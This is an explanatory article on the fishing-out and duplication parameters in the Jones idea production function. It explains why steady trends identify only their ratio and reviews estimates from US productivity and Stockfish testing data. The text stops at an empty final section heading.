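# Separating the fishing-out and duplication parameters in idea production functions

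## What are the fishing-out and duplication parameters?

An idea production function is an equation that relates research effort to the pace of technological progress. Economists use it to study why growth in rich countries has stayed fairly steady while the number of researchers has multiplied, and how fast a technology would advance if more people or machines worked on it. The most common version has separate parameters for two effects that slow progress. The fishing-out parameter sets how much harder research gets as the easy discoveries run out, and the duplication parameter sets how much having more researchers work at the same time makes each of them less productive.

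Suppose a programmer wants to make a slow program run faster. In the first week she doubles its speed by removing a calculation that the program needlessly repeats. The next doubling takes a month of work on how the program stores its data, and the one after that takes most of a year. This increase in the effort needed for each doubling is called fishing out. If a second programmer had started at the same time as the first, both would probably have found the repeated calculation that week, and their employer would have paid two salaries for one improvement. Such overlap between people working at the same time is called duplication.

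Duplication depends on how many people are working at the same time, so it ends as soon as the second programmer leaves. Fishing out is permanent because it depends on what people have already discovered. Once someone has found the easy fix, it is no longer there to discover, regardless of how many people were searching or how long they took.

### The law of motion

The equation reads:

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ

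Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) write it in this form in *Estimating Idea Production* and call it the Jones law of motion, after the economist Charles I. Jones, who introduced it in 1995.

**A** is the level of technology. The left-hand side is its growth rate, the amount A rises per unit of time divided by A. Jones meant total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. Economists have since applied the law to computer chips, crops and medicine. In the programmer's case, A is the speed of the program.

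**I** is the research input, the amount of research effort at a given time. It can be a head count, a sum of money or a number of experiments.

**θ** is a constant that sets the overall scale. Counting researchers in thousands instead of individually changes θ but not the two exponents. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which applies the law to AI software, θ affects how fast technology grows in the long run, but not whether growth speeds up or dies away.

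**λ**, the duplication parameter, is the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when research input at a given moment is 1% higher. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only about 41%, and doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

In their textbook *Introduction to Economic Growth*, Jones and Vollrath call this the "stepping on toes" effect and compare it to traffic. Each driver on a motorway slows the others by too little to notice, but the delays add up to a traffic jam. Similarly, a single researcher sees no diminishing returns in her own work, although some of what she discovers is not new to the world.

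The name "duplication parameter" can mislead a little, because λ measures how waste grows with the size of the research effort, not how much waste there is. If one experiment in ten repeats another team's work no matter how many teams are active, λ is still 1, and the duplication lowers θ instead. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) cites a model by Zeira in which firms race for patents and duplicate one another even though λ is 1. It also cites Kremer, who considered values above 1 because researchers might help one another more as their numbers grow.

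Differences in talent, as well as duplication, can push λ below 1. If the best scientists are hired first, later recruits add less, so a head count makes extra researchers appear to be worth less and less. Bloom and colleagues correct for this by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. A weaker researcher on a lower salary then counts as a smaller addition to I, so the difference in talent no longer lowers λ.

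**β**, the fishing-out parameter, measures how strongly the growth rate from a given research input falls as A rises. If β is 0, the same team can keep up the same percentage growth forever. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate the team can achieve, and if β is 2, each doubling cuts it to a quarter.

The value of β depends on how A is measured. When engineers halve the width of a transistor, twice as many fit along the edge of a chip and four times as many fit on its surface. If the growth rate falls by half over that step, β is 1 when A is the number along the edge and 0.5 when A is the number on the surface. λ is the same for both. Erdil and colleagues suggest using a measure of A that should eventually grow exponentially when research input does. Chess players rate engines on the Elo scale, so Epoch AI converts the rating gains of the engine Stockfish into equivalent amounts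 of computing time before applying the law.

The last quantity is the ratio **r** = λ/β, the returns to research. It is the number of times A eventually doubles when research input doubles once. If r is 2, permanently doubling research input eventually makes technology four times what it would otherwise have been. Many pairs of λ and β give the same r.

### Where the equation came from

The law of motion corrects Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, in which the yearly number of new ideas is proportional both to the number of researchers and to the stock of existing ideas. In the notation above, Romer's model has λ = 1, which means researchers don't duplicate each other's work, and β = 0, which means percentage growth doesn't get harder to achieve as ideas accumulate.

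With those two values, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so a country or a world that keeps adding researchers should grow faster and faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, because research effort had risen enormously over the twentieth century and growth rates had not. The paper proposed a modified version of Romer's model that fits the record and lets λ and β take other values. With β above 0, a growing research force can produce a steady growth rate, because the extra researchers make up for the greater difficulty of the work.

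Others had reached results of this kind before Jones. *Growth* (Jones 1998), a short review of the field, lists similar models by Phelps, Nordhaus and Judd from the 1960s to the 1980s, and groups later papers by Kortum and Segerstrom with Jones's own. It also describes a competing fix, in which several economists, including Young and Peretto, kept Romer's β = 0 for each product but assumed that a larger economy makes more kinds of product. Researchers then spread out across the products, so the number working on each one stays the same and growth holds steady without research getting harder.

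That rival explanation is why Bloom and colleagues studied single technologies, such as computer chips and seed yields. They found that growth per researcher falls there too, which is evidence against the idea that the economy-wide figures merely reflect research effort spreading out. But growth per researcher falls both when A is higher and β is above 0, and when more people work at once and λ is below 1. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 as a benchmark, which attributes the whole decline to β.

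In the special case where λ and β are both 0, technology grows at the constant rate θ regardless of how much research is done. Erdil and colleagues point out that older growth theory assumes this, treating progress as coming from outside the model.

### Notation and names

Many papers write the law in terms of the number of new ideas instead of the growth rate:

dA/dt = θ I^λ A^φ

Dividing both sides by A gives the first version, with β = 1 − φ. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, says he switches between the two. He likes β because it is normally positive. φ is appealing because its sign shows whether past discoveries help or hinder new ones.

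| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Also appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | technology | level of productivity, efficiency or knowledge | |
| I | research input | research effort at a moment | R, S, E, L_A, H_A |
| θ | scale constant | absorbs units and overall efficiency | δ, ν |
| λ | duplication parameter | % rise in the pace of progress from 1% more simultaneous research input | |
| β | fishing-out parameter | how strongly growth from a given input falls as A rises | 1 − φ |
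| φ | knowledge exponent | how the number of new ideas from a given input changes as A rises | 1 − β |
| r | returns to research | doublings of A that eventually follow one doubling of I | λ/β, or λ/(1 − φ) |

The terms used with the two versions are easy to confuse. Jones and Vollrath, whose textbook model follows Jones's 1995 paper, reserve "fishing-out" for φ below 0, where a fixed team produces fewer new ideas each year as the stock of ideas grows. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, illustrates this with a pond stocked with only a hundred fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Later work uses a looser standard. In his 2021 survey, Jones describes ideas as "getting harder to find" whenever β is above 0, where an idea means a proportional improvement, such as 1% more output, rather than a single invention.

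An example from Jones and Vollrath shows how much these standards differ. Suppose a fixed group of researchers produces 100 new ideas every year. By the first standard, ideas are not getting harder to find, because the group's annual output never falls. But the same 100 ideas add 10% to a stock of 1,000 and only 1% to a stock of 10,000, so ideas are getting harder to find by the second standard. Here φ is 0 and β is 1. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

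| β | φ | New ideas per year from a fixed team, as A rises | Growth rate from a fixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | above 1 | rise faster than A | rises |
| 0 | 1 | rise in step with A | constant (Romer's case) |
| between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 | rise more slowly than A | falls |
| 1 | 0 | constant | falls in inverse proportion to A |
| above 1 | below 0 | fall | falls faster still ("fishing-out" in the narrow sense) |

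In *Are ideas being fished out?*, Klüppel and Knott still use "fishing out" in the narrow sense. They estimate a knowledge production function for American firms and find that firms with more knowledge produce more new knowledge, so they reject fishing out as the explanation for declining research productivity. In the table's terms, a positive φ rules out a β of 1 or more, but not a β between 0 and 1, where percentage growth still gets harder.

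β, like the exponent φ, is a net figure that combines two opposing effects of old discoveries. They use up the easy finds, but they also supply tools for making new ones. Jones and Vollrath call this second effect "standing on shoulders" and give calculus and the laser as examples. A field with rapid depletion and excellent tools can therefore have the same β as a field with little of either.

### What it means to identify a parameter

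In statistics, data identify a parameter if an ideal, unlimited supply of the same kind of data would determine its value. For example, a café does not display its prices, every customer orders one coffee and one bun, and each receipt shows only a total of six pounds. The coffee might cost four pounds and the bun two, or the other way round, and a million more such receipts would not settle which. The receipts identify the sum of the prices but neither price. Adding one receipt for two coffees and one bun would identify both.

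Having too little data is a different problem. Suppose the café's printer smudges the totals, so that each is legible only to within fifty pence. You could estimate the total roughly from ten receipts and more accurately from ten thousand, but you still couldn't work out the price of a bun. Real data often have both problems. If a few customers order something slightly unusual and their receipts are smudged too, a statistician can separate the prices in principle, but only with a very wide margin of error.

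Failing to identify a parameter is sometimes harmless. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) includes a parameter for how strongly the stock of ideas, A, raises output. He notes that it "cannot be identified" because nobody observes ideas directly. A large stock of feeble ideas and a small stock of powerful ones would produce the same output. Jones picks a convenient value, which for his purposes only sets the units in which he measures A.

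When technology and research input both grow along steady trends, the data identify r but not λ and β separately, so λ = 1 with β = 2 fits exactly as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 1. Either pair works for a forecast in which the trends continue, but the choice between them can matter in other cases.

Human research effort has mostly grown gradually, as universities trained more scientists and firms hired them. Jones's 2021 survey considers the prospect that AI could augment or replace human researchers. Automated research would break the trend of gradual growth, because software can be copied far faster than a scientist can be trained. Bloom and colleagues remark that duplication could well matter if a society tried to double its research within a single year, but they would expect a milder effect if the increase came slowly. A sudden thousandfold rise in research input would be a much larger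 change than that doubling. It would initially make progress a thousand times faster if λ = 1, but about 32 times faster if λ = 0.5, even if r were the same in both cases. If better AI software then supplied still more research labour, the initial pace of progress would also affect how soon the next increase arrived.

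## Why does a steady trend reveal only the ratio, and what would reveal both?

Suppose the research input into a technology has grown by exactly 6% every year, the technology has improved by exactly 3% every year, and both have been recorded without error. An economist who accepts the law of motion can use these records to calculate r, the ratio of λ and β, but she can't find either parameter separately, however far back the records go.

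### On a steady trend

Taking logarithms turns the law of motion into a sum. Writing g for the growth rate of A:

ln g = ln θ + λ ln I − β ln A

The logarithm of a quantity rises at that quantity's growth rate. If g_I is the growth rate of research input and g_A is the steady growth rate of technology, then λ ln I rises by λ·g_I a year and β ln A rises by β·g_A. The left-hand side doesn't move, because growth on a steady trend is constant. The two changes on the right must therefore cancel:

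λ·g_I = β·g_A

The ratio r = λ/β therefore equals g_A/g_I. In the example, r is 3/6, or 0.5, so two doublings of research input eventually produce one doubling of technology.

The algebra can't go any further, because the economist can pick any λ she likes and still fit the records perfectly. She sets β equal to λ·g_I/g_A, which here is 2λ, and then chooses θ so that the law gives 3% growth in the first year. It will give 3% in every later year too. Every 23 years or so, research input quadruples and technology doubles, and the two effects on growth cancel for each of these pairs:

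| λ | β | Effect on growth of four times the input | Effect on growth of twice the technology | Growth rate after 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | multiplies it by 4 | divides it by 4 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1 | multiplies it by 2 | divides it by 2 | 3% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | multiplies it by 1.41 | divides it by 1.41 | 3% |

θ can't settle the matter. If the records begin with 1,000 researchers and A equal to 1, the three pairs need a θ of 0.00003, 0.00095 and 0.0053. Nobody has a separate measurement of θ to compare with these numbers. Further years of data are like further receipts from the café for one coffee and one bun.

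This result holds even if the trend can't last forever. Jones, in his 2002 paper on American growth, distinguishes a balanced growth path, which an economy could stay on indefinitely, from a constant growth path, where growth rates are steady for now but can't remain so. He places the United States after 1950 on a constant growth path, because researchers made up a rising share of the workforce and that share can't exceed 100%. While the growth rates held steady, their ratio still gave r.

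### Off the trend

If growth is free to change, the same step gives a more general equation:

d(ln g)/dt = λ·g_I − β·g

The left-hand side is the percentage rate at which the growth rate is changing. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, use an equivalent form, which in the present notation is d(ln g)/dt = β·(r·g_I − g). When g is above r·g_I, the bracket is negative and technology growth slows down, and when g is below it, growth speeds up. So if research input keeps growing at a constant rate, technology growth settles at r·g_I, wherever it started.

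How quickly g settles depends on λ. The gap between g and its resting point shrinks at a rate of β·g a year. Close to the resting point, g is almost equal to r·g_I, so the rate is almost β·r·g_I, which equals λ·g_I because β·r is λ. If input grows at 6% a year, a small gap closes at 6% a year when λ is 1, 3% when λ is 0.5 and 1.5% when λ is 0.25. It halves in about 12, 23 and 46 years respectively.

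The steady trend lacked this information. The economist gets r from the resting point and λ from the speed of adjustment, then divides λ by r to get β.

Stronger duplication, meaning a lower λ, makes adjustment slower because the comparison holds r fixed, so a lower λ comes with a lower β. Growth returns to its resting point because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and a lower β weakens this effect.

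A freeze in research input would reveal β more directly. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the term λ·g_I would disappear and growth would fall at a rate of β·g. Starting from 3%, growth would halve in about 17 years if β is 2, 33 years if β is 1 and 67 years if β is 0.5. Combining β with the ratio from the earlier trend would again give λ.

Leaving the trend also has a cost, because dividing one growth rate by the other no longer gives r. Writing s for d(ln g)/dt and rearranging the equation gives:

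r = g / (g_I − s/λ)

When growth is constant, s is zero and λ drops out. Otherwise the economist needs λ even to work out the ratio. If input growth doubled from 6% to 12% tomorrow, technology would still be growing at 3% on the first day, so simple division would give 0.25, although r would still be 0.5. The correction s/λ is small when λ is large, but at low values of λ the simple division can mislead. Erdil and colleagues prove a related result that if research input rises continuously, the ratio of average growth rates approaches the true r as λ becomes very large.

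Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, face this difficulty with AI research. They take algorithmic efficiency to have tripled each year. Efficiency rises when training a model to a given level of capability needs less computing power. They assume that research effort also tripled each year, so they estimate r at about 1. That estimate would fit if both parameters were 1 or if both were 0.3. They note that the method is exact only when growth is constant, and they don't expect that to last if AI starts to accelerate its own development. Input growth may already have changed. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

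### A sudden jump in research

Now suppose the government doubles research input, I, overnight, and it then keeps growing at 6% a year. Technology, A, can't jump with it, because A changes only as researchers make discoveries. On the first day, only I has changed in the law of motion, so the growth rate of A is immediately multiplied by 2^λ, or by m^λ if research input jumps by a factor of m.

The eventual effect on the level of technology, by contrast, depends only on the ratio r = λ/β. Once growth returns to its resting rate of 3%, the law of motion makes A proportional to I^(λ/β), or I^r. Research input stays at twice what it would have been, so technology ends up 2^0.5 times what it would have been, a gain of 41%. If research input jumps by a factor of m, technology eventually rises by a factor of m^r relative to its original path.

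| λ | β | Growth just after the doubling | Half-life of a small gap | Growth 20 years later | Gain in A after 10 years | Gain after 50 years | Eventual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.0% | 12 years | 3.5% | 20% | 40% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.2% | 23 years | 3.6% | 11% | 32% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.6% | 46 years | 3.4% | 5% | 21% | 41% |

If input doubled and growth rose from 3% to 4.2%, an economist could calculate λ immediately. Growth rose by a factor of about 1.4, which is roughly 2^0.5, so λ is about 0.5. The old trend had already given her the ratio r = λ/β = 0.5, so β is about 1.

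The timing of her measurements matters. Twenty years after the doubling, growth is between 3.4% and 3.6% in all three cases, because the pairs with the largest initial rise also adjust the fastest. If she first measured the growth rate then, it would tell her almost nothing about λ. The level of technology would still differ between the cases, but she could use it only if she knew what the level would have been without the extra researchers.

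The half-lives in the table are also only approximate for a change this large. The gap shrinks at rate β·g, which is faster than λ·g_I when growth is well above its resting point. If λ is 1, growth falls halfway from 6% back to 3% in about 7 years instead of 12. For the other two pairs, this takes 18 and 41 years.

### What the data must contain

The economist can separate the parameters only if the growth rate of research input changes quickly compared with the half-lives above. If it drifted from 6% down to 4% over many centuries, technology growth would stay close to r·g_I throughout. The economist would keep confirming r without learning how fast growth adjusts.

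Whether input growth has varied in practice can depend on what counts as research. Ha and Howitt calculate that growth in the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development (R&D) fell more than threefold after 1953, both in the United States and in a group of five large economies. Much of this apparently useful variation comes from the American defence and space programmes, which expanded rapidly in the 1950s and early 1960s. When Ha and Howitt remove an estimate of the researchers on those programmes from the American figures, the decline is no longer statistically significant.

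There must also be enough observations. Erdil and colleagues solve the law of motion exactly for the change in technology between two dates:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β·θ × (the sum of I^λ over the time between t₁ and t₂)

The sum here is the integral, between the two dates, of research input raised to the power λ. If the economist knows research input throughout, every two successive values of A give her one equation. She has three unknowns, θ, λ and β, so she needs three equations, and therefore at least four values of A if the data contain no noise. Even the simplest kind of noise adds a fourth unknown, its typical size, which requires another observation. Four values are not always enough, because if they come from a steady trend, all the parameter pairs in the example satisfy the resulting equations. The same would be true of four thousand values from that trend.

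The change in research input must also have a cause unrelated to how well the research is going. Suppose a laboratory has a lucky year, in which growth rises from 3% to 3.6% without any additional effort. Investors notice, and the laboratory hires 5% more staff before the year is out. Anyone who looks only at the annual totals will see 5% more research alongside 20% faster progress and conclude that λ is close to 4. Conversely, if managers add people to a project because it is stuck, more research coincides with slower progress, and λ appears too low or even negative.

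The economist therefore wants changes in research input that are unrelated to how well the research is going, such as those caused by a budget decision made for other reasons. For the same reason, θ must stay constant or at least change independently of research input. If better laboratory equipment from another industry arrives just as hiring speeds up, she will attribute the equipment's effect to the new staff.

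Delays also make λ harder to estimate. If a discovery takes five years to show up in measured productivity, growth won't rise as soon as research doubles, and an economist who expects an immediate response will underestimate λ.

### Long-run and error-correction estimates

Economists who work with long time series usually do this in two stages, first looking for a long-run relationship between technology and research input. Two series are cointegrated if each drifts away from any fixed level but some combination of them does not. Under the law of motion, if input growth fluctuates around a stable average, ln A and ln I both rise indefinitely, but ln A − r·ln I stays close to a constant. A regression of ln A on ln I over a long period therefore has a slope of r.

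The second stage is an error-correction regression of each year's growth on how far ln A − r·ln I was from its usual value the year before. When technology is ahead of the level that research input can support, the following year's growth should be below average, and the coefficient measures how far below. Near the trend, that coefficient is −λ·g_I, the speed of adjustment again, which would be −0.06, −0.03 or −0.015 for the three pairs in the example. If λ is 0.5 and technology is 1% ahead, growth over the next year should be about 2.97% instead of 3%.

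Those three hundredths of a percentage point help to explain why the second stage is so much harder than the first. Research input rises elevenfold over forty years of 6% growth, so ordinary measurement error, or a boom that temporarily distorts the figures by a few per cent, barely alters the slope of the long-run line. But the speed of adjustment has to be estimated from small departures from that line, and booms and measurement errors can easily be larger than the effect the economist is looking for. Two of the requirements above conflict here, because the fast changes in research input that contain the most information about λ are also the most likely to share a cause with fast changes in productivity.

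Bottazzi and Peri (2005), in *The International Dynamics of R&D and Innovation*, carried out both stages for fifteen rich countries between 1973 and 1999. They measured each country's technology by its accumulated patents and its research input by the number of people working in R&D, and they allowed for knowledge from abroad. Their long-run slope, which corresponds to r, was 0.79 when they allowed only for permanent differences between countries, and about 0.30 when they also gave each country its own time trend. The trend terms absorb steady growth whatever its source, so even the long-run ratio depends on how much of that growth the economist attributes to research. FORRT's replication database entry for the paper lists a 2014 study by Bottasso and colleagues that reproduced the baseline estimates and found the main results robust to a different statistical method.

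For the second stage, Bottazzi and Peri estimated an adjustment coefficient of −0.07, which taken alone implies that a gap halves in about ten years. The coefficient doesn't translate directly into λ, because in their model a tenth of the patent stock becomes obsolete each year, which speeds up adjustment, and because their regression also includes recent changes in research and in knowledge at home and abroad.

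They dealt with the problem of research luck by assuming that a surprise increase in innovation can affect research employment in the same year, but a surprise increase in research employment can affect the stock of knowledge only later. This let them trace the effects of each kind of surprise separately. An unexpected burst of American innovation was followed by higher research employment in the United States and abroad, with the largest response after five to ten years. This is evidence that success in research attracts researchers, so an economist can't safely ignore that effect. The method deals with the problem only if the timing assumption is correct, which is hard to check with annual data.

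The two stages also depend on a long-run relationship existing. Ha and Howitt looked for one between American productivity and several measures of research input, and their tests couldn't reject the hypothesis that there was none. They preferred the rival explanation, in which a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products. As they acknowledge, failing to detect a relationship doesn't prove that it is absent, and very slow adjustment could hide it in fifty years of data. A low λ would make adjustment slow in this way.

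### How Jones handled the problem

Jones's 2002 paper goes through most of these steps for a single country. He used American productivity from 1950 to 1993 and the number of scientists and engineers engaged in R&D in France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, because Americans also benefit from ideas discovered elsewhere. Productivity grew by 1.46% a year and the number of researchers by 4.83%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.30. His long-run regressions gave 0.32 or 0.31, depending on which variable he put on the left-hand side.

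American productivity growth had slowed during the period, so the economy wasn't quite on a steady trend, and Jones estimated an error-correction equation that allowed for the slowdown. When he left both parameters free, he estimated λ at 4.5, which is hard to reconcile with any duplication. He thought this was implausible and attributed it to the business cycle, since booms raise measured productivity and also encourage firms to do more research. The standard error was 2.4, so the estimate was imprecise as well as probably biased.

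He therefore stopped estimating λ and fixed it at 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in turn, arguing that a reasonable value lay between 0.25 and 1. The resulting estimates of r were 0.18, 0.12 and 0.08, respectively.

These estimates of r differ because growth was slowing. In the formula r = g / (g_I − s/λ), a negative s makes the denominator larger, and more so when λ is low. If the growth rate had been falling by about 3.4% of itself each year, Jones's average growth rates would give an r of 0.18, 0.13 and 0.08, very close to what he found. So the assumed λ affected r, the one quantity the trend was supposed to reveal without an assumption about λ. Jones concluded that uncertainty about the right specification mattered more than the statistical error in any single estimate, and he used values of r from 0.05 to 0.33 in the rest of the paper.

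That range was narrow enough to answer his main question, which was how much of American growth came from growth in the total workforce of the five countries. Only this source could continue once the share of people doing research stopped rising. The answer depends only on r, and was between 3% and 20% of growth in output per hour. His conclusion that more than 80% came from temporary sources, mainly a rising research share and more years of schooling, holds across the whole range.

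Jones also asked what would happen to productivity after the research share levelled off. The answer depends on λ, so he reported results for all three values of λ. In his calculation, growth in the number of researchers drops to 1% a year and productivity growth starts at 1.46%. The table shows how long productivity growth would take to move halfway to its new long-run rate, first according to the approximate rule and then exactly, with r set to 0.20.

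| Assumed λ | Half-life from the λ·g_I rule | Exact half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 years | 13 years |
| 0.5 | 139 years | 26 years |
| 0.25 | 277 years | 51 years |

The rule is badly wrong here because growth starts at about seven times its resting rate of 0.2%, so the gap at first closes about seven times as fast as the rule implies. But the exact half-life still quadruples as λ falls from 1 to 0.25, even though r stays the same. Fifty years after the research share stopped rising, productivity would be 32% below its old trend if λ is 1 and 17% below if λ is 0.25.

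## How far do real time series separate them?

In his 2002 paper, Jones couldn't get a believable value of λ from 44 years of American data. Erdil and colleagues made three further attempts in 2024, using a longer American series, the testing records of a chess program, and several fields of computer science for which they had only an average rate of progress. Only the chess records gave fairly precise values for both parameters.

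### American productivity

The American data come from Bloom and colleagues and cover 1948 to 2014. A is total factor productivity. I, the research input, is US investment in intellectual property divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which turns dollars into a rough number of researchers. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year on average and research input by 5.15%. Both rose so steadily that the correlation between them is 0.974.

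On a steady trend, the logarithms of A and I move in perfect step and have a correlation of 1. The correlation here is 0.974, so a straight-line relationship with one series can account for 0.974², or about 95%, of the variation in the other. A regression can tell λ from β only when research input and technology move separately, so it has to rely on the remaining 5%.

Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much this matters. If the correlation is ρ, separating the two parameters takes 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many observations as it would if the series were uncorrelated. For the American data:

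1/(1 − 0.974²) = 1/0.0513 ≈ 19.5

The 67 yearly observations are therefore worth only about 67/19.5, or 3.4, uncorrelated ones.

| Correlation | Observations needed, relative to no correlation | What 67 observations are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 13 |
| 0.974 | 19.5 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1 |

At the same correlation, it would take about 1,300 years of data to match 67 uncorrelated observations. Even that is an underestimate, because the correlation gets closer to 1 the longer both series stay close to their trends.

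This problem affects the ratio r much less. An economist who overestimates λ on data like these must also overestimate β by a similar proportion to fit the trend, so most of the error cancels when she divides one estimate by the other.

Erdil and colleagues couldn't use an ordinary regression because it requires the logarithm of the growth rate, which doesn't exist when growth is negative, and American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983. Instead they added random fluctuations to the law of motion and used maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed series most probable. To measure the uncertainty, they used bootstrapping, refitting the model to 100 artificially varied versions of the data and recording how widely the estimates spread.

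Their best fit has a λ of 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and a β of 5.42, with a standard error of 2.51. The approximate 95% confidence intervals, two standard errors on either side, run from −0.3 to 3.0 for λ and from 0.4 to 10.4 for β. Jones's own free estimate of λ was so imprecise that its range overlaps with this one, so the two fits don't contradict each other, but neither gives much information about duplication.

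The best fit for r is 0.245, but its standard error is 17.4. r is a ratio, which becomes enormous when its denominator is close to zero, and Erdil and colleagues say the true standard error is infinite. In 6 of the 100 bootstrap runs λ was negative, which would mean that adding researchers slows progress. Without those runs, the median r was 0.25 and the standard error fell to 0.056.

They also tested whether λ could be zero, in which case research input would have no effect on progress. Letting λ vary improves the fit, but if λ were zero, chance alone would produce an improvement this large about 13% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. The bootstrap runs suggest a figure of about 6%, which is also above the threshold.

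The test fails because of the same collinearity, so its failure doesn't show that research is useless. The pairs of λ and β that fit a steady trend equally well include very small values of both, down to λ = 0 and β = 0, and the American series is too close to a steady trend to exclude them. The same estimate is also compatible with a λ of 0.25, 1 or 2.5, and so with heavy duplication, no duplication, or researchers who help one another more as their numbers grow.

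The narrow margin of error on r therefore depends on assuming that research matters, meaning that λ is well above zero. Under that assumption, r is about 0.25 and β is also well above zero, so ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues, who set λ to 1, got a β of about 3.1 and an r of 0.32 from these data. Erdil and colleagues consider such results reliable for anyone who accepts the assumption, but they point out that the data lend it little support. Anyone who believes that a growing research force drove American productivity therefore needs other reasons for believing it.

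There are many other reasons to think that research raises productivity, so the result is probably better evidence of a problem with the data than of research having no effect. Investment in intellectual property may be a poor measure of the effort that raises economy-wide productivity. Erdil and colleagues think that a measure of research input should at least allow λ = 0 to be rejected before anyone uses it for predictions. They report that, in practice, often no measure meets this standard.

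### The Stockfish chess engine

Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest, which keeps a daily count of completed tests. Erdil and colleagues used this count as the research input. For A, they used 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength over about a decade, counting each gain of 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency.

Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate board positions. Under a model that allows only small random fluctuations, a jump like this would be nearly impossible, and the model's estimates could be badly distorted. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a random process that permits occasional large upward jumps.

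The number of tests per day didn't follow a steady trend, and its correlation with the engine's efficiency was much weaker than the one in the American data. As a result, the fit gives usable values for λ and β as well as for r. The table shows each estimate with its standard error in brackets.

| | American productivity | Error as a share of the estimate | Stockfish | Error as a share of the estimate |
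|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.33 (0.82) | 62% | 0.392 (0.079) | 20% |
| β | 5.42 (2.51) | 46% | 0.476 (0.066) | 14% |
| r | 0.25 (0.056), if λ is above 0 | 22% | 0.825 (0.15) | 18% |

The American data give a far more precise estimate of r than of either parameter. For Stockfish, all three estimates have similar margins of error, as expected when the two series move separately.

With these values, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%, and each doubling of the engine's efficiency slows it by about 28%. A λ of 1 is more than seven standard errors from the estimate, so if the model is right, running twice as many tests at once produces much less than twice as much progress.

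The evidence that research input matters at all is also stronger. If λ were zero, chance would produce an improvement in fit this large only about 0.4% of the time. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and tested how well it predicted the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the version with a free λ as under the version with λ fixed at zero. They chose the 80% cut-off so that the fitting data would include the jump in 2020, and they describe the free-λ version's advantage as slight.

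Erdil and colleagues' biggest concern is that testing effort may depend on how well the work is going, which could push the estimate of λ up or down. Economists often deal with this problem by finding an instrument, something that changes research input and affects progress only through that change. A company that lent computers to Fishtest for reasons unrelated to chess might provide one. They couldn't find a convincing instrument with enough data, so their standard errors leave out this source of error.

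The standard errors also assume that the model describes luck correctly. Good and bad luck tend to cancel over many tests if each test's luck is independent, but not if all the tests on a given day share the same luck. Erdil and colleagues found that such modeling choices substantially change the estimates of λ, β and r. In the model they used for Stockfish, more testing makes the random fluctuations larger, by an amount that depends on λ. The estimate of λ therefore depends on how erratic progress was during heavy testing, as well as on how fast it was.

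Even so, this is the best of the three cases, and Epoch AI, where the authors worked, gives it more weight than their results for other kinds of software.

### Why dividing the growth rates misleads

The number of tests grew by 23% a year on average, and Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.825.

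If r is 0.825, 23% growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. The engine was improving much faster than that, so under the fitted law its growth must have been slowing. A small gap between actual and long-run growth closes at a rate of λ times the growth rate of research input, or 0.392 × 23% ≈ 9% a year. At that rate, the gap takes nearly 8 years to halve, and the whole record covers only about a decade.

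A simplified calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose that the number of tests grew by a steady 23% a year, that efficiency growth averaged 55% a year over the first ten years, and that the law held exactly with the fitted values of λ and β. Efficiency growth must then have started at about 165% a year. The table shows this imaginary engine over 40 years.

| Years since the start | Current growth of A | Current growth divided by 23% | Average growth so far divided by 23% |
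|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 43% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 30% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 22% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 19% | 0.8 | 1.3 |

An economist who used only the current growth rate would get close to the true r after about 20 years. If she used the average growth rate since the beginning, as people usually do with short and noisy records, her estimate would still be more than 50% too high after 40 years, because the average would include the rapid early progress.

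The real engine progressed less smoothly than this. Part of its 55% average came from the jump in 2020, which counts as rare luck in the fitted model but as an ordinary result of testing in simple division. The calculation also assumes that the fitted values are right, but it shows that even the ratio can be badly wrong if λ is small and the record is short.

This matters for AI research, where Cunningham and colleagues used the same division to get an r of about 1. They defend it on the grounds that algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth and steady, which is the right condition to check. They also list measuring returns to research away from a steady trend as future work. For Stockfish, whether r came out well above 1 or slightly below it depended on this. In the simplest models, if AI software did all the research on AI software with a fixed amount of hardware, progress would speed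 up when r is above 1 and slow down when it is below 1.

### Fields with a single growth rate

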